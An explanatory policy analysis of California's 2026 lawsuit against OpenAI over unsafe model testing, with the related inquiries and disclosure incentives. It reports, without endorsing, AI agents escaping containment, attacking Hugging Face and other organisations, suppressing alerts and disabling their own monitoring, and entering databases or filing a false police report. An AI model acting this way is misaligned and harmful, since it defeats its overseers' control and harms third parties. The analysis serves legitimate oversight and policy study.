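California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), his office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

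The suit alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues in the nuisance claim that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

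The first claim most resembles an official's check of a safety claim because it compares OpenAI's public statements with its actions. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Assurance that Bonta attributes to OpenAI | What he sets against it | Evidence already public |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI's August account of the warnings before the breach |
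| Test environments were secure enough to contain the models | Agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations | OpenAI's disclosures since July |
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | Agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's report of early October |
| OpenAI had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed protections from models during experiments | OpenAI's statement that it had reduced safeguards for the hacking tests |

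According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites a research report that OpenAI published in November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This is weaker evidence that earlier assurances were misleading, because OpenAI may have learned of the problem only after giving them. To use the finding, the state would need to show that OpenAI already knew about the problem when it gave the assurances.

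This evidence includes no scores from dangerous-capability evaluations, but such scores could still matter. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models "it knew to be dangerous", and a system card that rates a model High in cyber would help prove that OpenAI knew this. A developer's evaluation results can therefore count against it even if they are accurate and well reported.

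One of Bonta's allegations is that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed protections during testing, but a pre-mitigation test requires this. If a court treated the removal itself as wrongful, developers would have a reason to stop running the tests that best show what a model can do. A stronger complaint is that a company testing a skilled hacking model without safeguards needs much better containment and monitoring than OpenAI had.

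### Why the state used general law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow "its own internal policies". If those policies include the published framework, the alleged failure might also violate SB 53.

Several reasons probably explain why Bonta chose consumer law over SB 53. Mission Local noted that a state official had already told legislators the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, and OpenAI could argue that a general assurance about secure test environments was about neither. Some of the assurances may also date from before 2026, when the law took effect. Under consumer law, Bonta can challenge a misleading statement without proving that the danger could have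 reached 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The remedies also differ. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. For a company of OpenAI's size, those orders could matter far more than a penalty under SB 53.

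The civil penalty in the suit is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so a defendant would need 400 violations to owe the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it instead counted every person who saw a misleading assurance, and a million people had seen one, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Neither method is certain to be used, and the second would probably face a strong challenge.

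SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to support a claim. An official reading later filings should look for references to OpenAI's framework, since a ruling on it could help answer the question the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute left open.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major developer has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. The Associated Press also quotes him as saying that OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

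These points matter more to what a court should order than to whether OpenAI misled anyone. Stronger safeguards in September could persuade a judge that OpenAI has already made some of the changes the state wants, but they don't make an assurance from June accurate. The same problem at other companies is a good reason to investigate them too, but it would not excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI.

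The allegations are untested. California Attorney General Bonta makes them "based on information and belief", the usual wording for claims that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. IBTimes UK reported after the filing that no court had ruled on either claim. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", but this statement adds no evidence.

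### Suspending access to a model

A government can also restrict a model instead of pursuing its developer over a claim. In June 2026, a US directive suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had warned in a system card from the same month about what Mythos 5 could do for well-resourced attackers, which could have worried any government.

The timing doesn't show that the card prompted the directive. The government might have acted on classified tests, intelligence about foreign users, or trade concerns. Before citing the directive as an example of a regulator using published evaluations, an official should check whether the government's stated reasons mention a particular test or score. The suspension also doesn't show that Anthropic made a false claim, since accurate published results could still have alarmed the government. The suspension applied to foreign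 access, so it didn't address misuse by people in the United States.

The EU has a clearer way to act because the Commission can restrict a model. The Commission had not announced any restriction by early December, though its questions about escaped agents could still lead to fines.

### Other inquiries and lawsuits

Fifteen states have jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI describes the main model in the breach as internal-only. A release would trigger publication duties that internal testing doesn't, and the company can easily rebut an official who confuses the two.

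Reuters reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but this doesn't show that the agency is examining their test results. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly caused users. Those cases show that states are willing to use general law against AI companies, though the suits concern dangers such as bad medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

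Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins a broader case, in which Public Citizen and three other private organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They cite press reports of agents entering an Australian health database, trying to hack a university's digital library and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. They want a court to make the companies change their conduct. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, so the case could fail before a court considers whether the companies acted unsafely.

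### Whether enforcement makes developers less candid

Both California disputes drew heavily on OpenAI's disclosures. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published the model's High rating and its doubts about the framework's wording. Bonta uses the company's reports on disabled monitoring and the difficulty of supervising capable models. A lawyer who followed these disputes might well advise a developer to publish less. If OpenAI had not described its monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, few people outside the company could have known that the monitoring fell short of the standard for internal use.

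The risk is greatest for details that no law requires. SB 53 requires summaries, so OpenAI could probably have met its duties without reporting how many hours red-teamers worked or how quickly the British institute broke the model's safeguards. Those are among the most useful facts in the card. A developer wanting to reduce its legal exposure could omit such details and still publish on time.

Mandatory publication stops a company from keeping a whole report private, but the company can still keep the report short. New York's office can write rules that require particular details, such as the number of attempts or a list of every test the developer ran. Once every large developer has to publish these details, a company that discloses them no longer takes a risk that its rivals avoid.

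Good-faith defences protect honest mistakes. If a developer reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak and an outsider finds one the next week, the original statement was still honest. California's defence doesn't cover a developer's breach of its own safety framework, so a company that admits to one gets no automatic protection. The state could treat prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty without a new law, because SB 53 already ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

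Penalties for omission can also make it risky for a developer to stay silent. SB 53 penalises a developer for leaving out a required report, but it is much harder to punish a company for omitting an unfavourable result from a short summary. Consumer law may help, because a company that advertised constant monitoring but didn't mention that agents had learned to switch it off could mislead people without saying anything false. A regulator would still have to discover the omission, so access to internal records and protection for employees who report problems are important.

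Developers may also promise less, which would be a more serious side effect, because a company with fewer commitments is less likely to break one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low bar because developers can choose their own plans and change them as needed. OpenAI responded to the ambiguity by announcing that future versions of its framework would state the narrower requirement more clearly. That would make the framework easier to enforce but would also confirm that fewer models need the safeguards. Solving this problem would take minimum standards for every framework, like the baseline that Governor Newsom's advisers have proposed, rather than good-faith defences.

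There is little evidence yet on how developers will react. OpenAI kept publishing critical findings after the February accusation, including the British institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. But OpenAI did both before the state sued. A fairer test would be to score each developer's cards from before and after November 2026 against the same checklist, to see whether details such as failed safeguards and testers' objections start to disappear.

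To reduce the harm, regulators should give the companies with the thinnest reports at least as much attention as they give OpenAI, even though a case against those companies takes more work and may have to start with outside tests or a demand for records. When a regulator does rely on a company's own disclosure, it should also specify the conduct that broke the law and seek a lower penalty than it would have if the company had hidden the problem.
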